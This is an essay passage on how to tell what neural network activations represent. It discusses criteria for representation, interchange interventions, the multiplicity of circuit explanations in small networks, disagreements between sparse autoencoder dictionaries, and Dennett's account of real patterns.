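With a language model, researchers can test more directly whether the system uses the information in an activation, by changing the activation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) includes use among three criteria for representation that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

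Harding imagines a version of BERT that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that BERT has classified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them. Harding proposes testing whether BERT uses information about part of speech by removing it from the activation and leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT uses that information, its judgements should get worse. The researcher could test for misrepresentation by correcting the activation to indicate that "waltzes" is a noun and checking whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

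*Representation in large language models* (2025) doesn't require that a representation could be wrong, and objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes their results less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets four criteria for beliefs. Two of them, accuracy and use, correspond to Harding's information and use. The other two, coherence and uniformity, require that a model's representations of truth fit together logically and work the same way across subjects.

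The objection about tasks matters when two readings nearly always go together. As Cox and colleagues suspected, a probe that seems to find a model's answer "no" may have found something more like "implausible". On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the activation carries information about both, and changing it changes the answer whichever reading is right. Looking for errors doesn't help either, because if a claim is surprising but true, "implausible" is correct and "no" is a mistake, so we must already know which the activation represents to know whether the model has made a mistake. It would help more to change the task by asking "Is this claim false?", since an implausible claim should then lead to "yes". If the same direction in the activations now pushes the model towards "yes", "implausible" is the better reading.

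### A test that any network can pass

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the interchange intervention, the standard test of whether a model uses a piece of information. In one task, the model should complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesis is that the model internally represents whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name.

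To test this, researchers run the model on that sentence and on another in which the first person is the giver. Call the two activations *h*₁ and *h*₂. A reversible map φ converts each activation into a new list of the same length, in which one block of numbers is supposed to hold the information about the giver. The researchers take this block from the second sentence and everything else from the first, convert the result back, and run the remaining layers on it:

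*h*′ = φ⁻¹(block from φ(*h*₂), rest from φ(*h*₁)).

If the hypothesis is right, the model should now complete the first sentence with "Kristi". The score is the proportion of swaps that have the predicted result. The researchers don't know the right φ in advance, so they train it to maximize the score and then test it on new pairs of sentences.

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia-410M, a small language model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. When the researchers allowed only linear maps, the score roughly followed the model's progress on the task and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. One would expect this if the model had learned the task by coming to represent who the giver was.

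But when φ was an eight-layer neural network, the score was nearly perfect at every stage, including before any training, when the model's weights were random and it couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some φ will match the two. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that would produce it. If the network never computes who the giver was, a flexible enough φ can then compute it from the activation and select a new activation that leads to the predicted word, so the algorithm is in φ and not in the network.

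The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, the flexible maps scored badly. So requiring a map to work on new material seems a good way to rule out many spurious readings. Restricting φ to linear maps also helps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests they too can supply some of the answer. As with usable information, the result depends on which readers one allows.

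### Many mechanisms for one network

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list all or nearly all of the possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computed the exclusive-or. The researchers asked which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network combined to do this, and which neurons acted as which gates.

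They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute the exclusive-or when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of treating its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations, and found about 536 ways on average. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two particular combinations of gates and looking for neurons that passed interchange interventions with a perfect score. They found 159 matches, including some for each combination.

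Suppose a network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and two neurons in its first hidden layer both compute A + B. Each neuron's value is then the number of inputs that are on. It can be read as computing OR if any value above 0 counts as "true", or AND if only 2 does. Exclusive-or is true when OR is true and AND is false, so either neuron could be the OR gate and the other the AND gate. Both descriptions fit everything the network does with its inputs.

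In this example, neither description seems right, because each neuron holds a count of how many inputs are on. We have to choose between them only if we require every neuron to be a logic gate. Méloux and colleagues allowed only two-valued readings, so some of the ambiguity they found may come from a similar restriction. However, the interchange interventions are a stricter test than consistency, and they also left many matches.

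As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match under the second. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models perform many tasks with the same neurons, which might narrow the choice further, but nobody can list every possible explanation for a network of that size. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear in larger models has to show why.

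### Features that depend on the starting point

The tests so far begin with a hypothesis about what a network represents. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its own list of candidates. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation *x* from a few items in a large dictionary. It first computes

*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*),

where σ sets most of the entries of *f* to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as *Df* + *c*. Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and the corresponding entry of *f* is how much of that feature is present. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping the number of active features small. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Many had hoped that the result would be a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

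Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this hope by training two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random values from which training began. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to be as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that use it to rebuild the activation.

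For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features in each dictionary, only 42 per cent were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000, the figure was 30 per cent. Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had no similar meaning. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in no other.

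Longer training and smaller dictionaries increased the overlap, and so did an older type of autoencoder, for which earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. The measure also compares features one at a time, so if one dictionary has a single feature where the other has two that add up to it, they count as different even though both dictionaries can express the same thing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is best regarded as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Their results are good evidence that a single dictionary is not a full list of a model's concepts, but weaker evidence that no such list exists, since the model was the same throughout and the disagreement may come from the autoencoders.

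Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete, and if none of its features can be broken down further. To test whether small dictionaries are complete, they added features one at a time from a 1,536-feature dictionary for GPT-2 to a 768-feature one. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary, such as one for the phrase "make sure", generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

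Larger dictionaries have a different fault. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only "blue square". Training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features at once, so it favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information.

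Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on a dictionary of 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. But such breakdowns accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original features, so the Einstein feature may not be just a combination of these parts. The study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical features exist, and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their purpose.

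Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) explores the idea that some features can't be broken down. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that autoencoder features contain hidden mixtures of meanings and duplicate one another. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible.

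### Real patterns

A dictionary with "blue" and "square" and one with "blue square" can both describe the same activation correctly. Dennett's general account of content allows for this. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real and compares them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a part of an object. It differs from other equally well-defined points, such as the centre of all the socks Dennett has ever lost, because it is useful for describing real forces.

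Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real uses the idea of compression. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which black and white bars alternate, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If any such description is shorter than the full list, the pattern is real, whether or not anyone has thought of it. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about

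900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)]

bits, where *p* is the proportion of dots that are exceptions. This comes to 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are exceptions and 730 bits if 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent it is the full 900, so describing the bars saves nothing, and Dennett would say that no pattern is left.

Two different patterns can pass this test equally well. Suppose it takes 10 bits to describe the bars and another 730 to list the exceptions, which are 25 per cent of the dots, for a total of 740. A more complicated pattern might take 318 bits to describe but leave only 10 per cent of the dots as exceptions, which need another 422, so the total is again 740. Someone who wants to predict individual dots will prefer the complicated pattern, which is right 90 per cent of the time instead of 75, while someone who wants a rule that is easy to remember will prefer the bars.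 Dennett thinks the same could happen with beliefs. Two people might explain a third person's behaviour by ascribing different beliefs to that person, and predict it about equally well while making different mistakes. He holds that there need be no deeper fact about which beliefs the person really has.

Sparse autoencoders involve a similar trade-off between brevity and accuracy. Leask and colleagues' smallest dictionary for GPT-2 used about 35 of its 768 features at a time, and their largest used about 44 of 98,304. Listing the active features by number takes about 340 bits with the small dictionary and 730 with the large one, but the large dictionary's reconstructions have less than half the error. Both capture real patterns in GPT-2's activations, and which is better depends on how much accuracy someone needs.

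Dennett's test does rule out some readings. The eight-layer maps that found an algorithm in an untrained network need long descriptions and fail on new names, so they predict little relative to their length. Dennett therefore holds that some readings are better than others, a view he calls mild realism and contrasts with the "industrial-strength" realism of the philosopher Jerry Fodor. For Fodor, ascribing beliefs to someone succeeds because the brain contains corresponding structures, which are like sentences in a language of thought. Someone who took this view of neural networks would say that one dictionary lists the network's own concepts, and that the entries in other dictionaries merely correlate with those concepts or mix them together.

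The picture of the bars suits Fodor's view because a program printed the bars and then added the noise, so one description matches how the picture was made. Nobody wrote a list of concepts into GPT-2, but it has a definite mechanism, and a realist can say that the right dictionary is the one whose features GPT-2's later layers respond to separately. The linear maps that improved as Pythia learned its task give the realist's claim some support.

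For the colours and shapes, researchers could test this by replacing "blue" with "red" in activations for squares, circles and triangles, including combinations left out of the autoencoder's training data. If the network then responded to all three shapes as it does to red ones, that would favour the dictionary of six features. If the replacement worked for squares but not for circles, the network would seem to handle at least some combinations as units, which would favour the dictionary of nine. But both dictionaries might predict the results of every such intervention equally well and with equal effort. A realist would then have to say what else makes one of them the one the network uses. Dennett and Kinsbourne put the same kind of question to anyone who proposed a candidate for property K.
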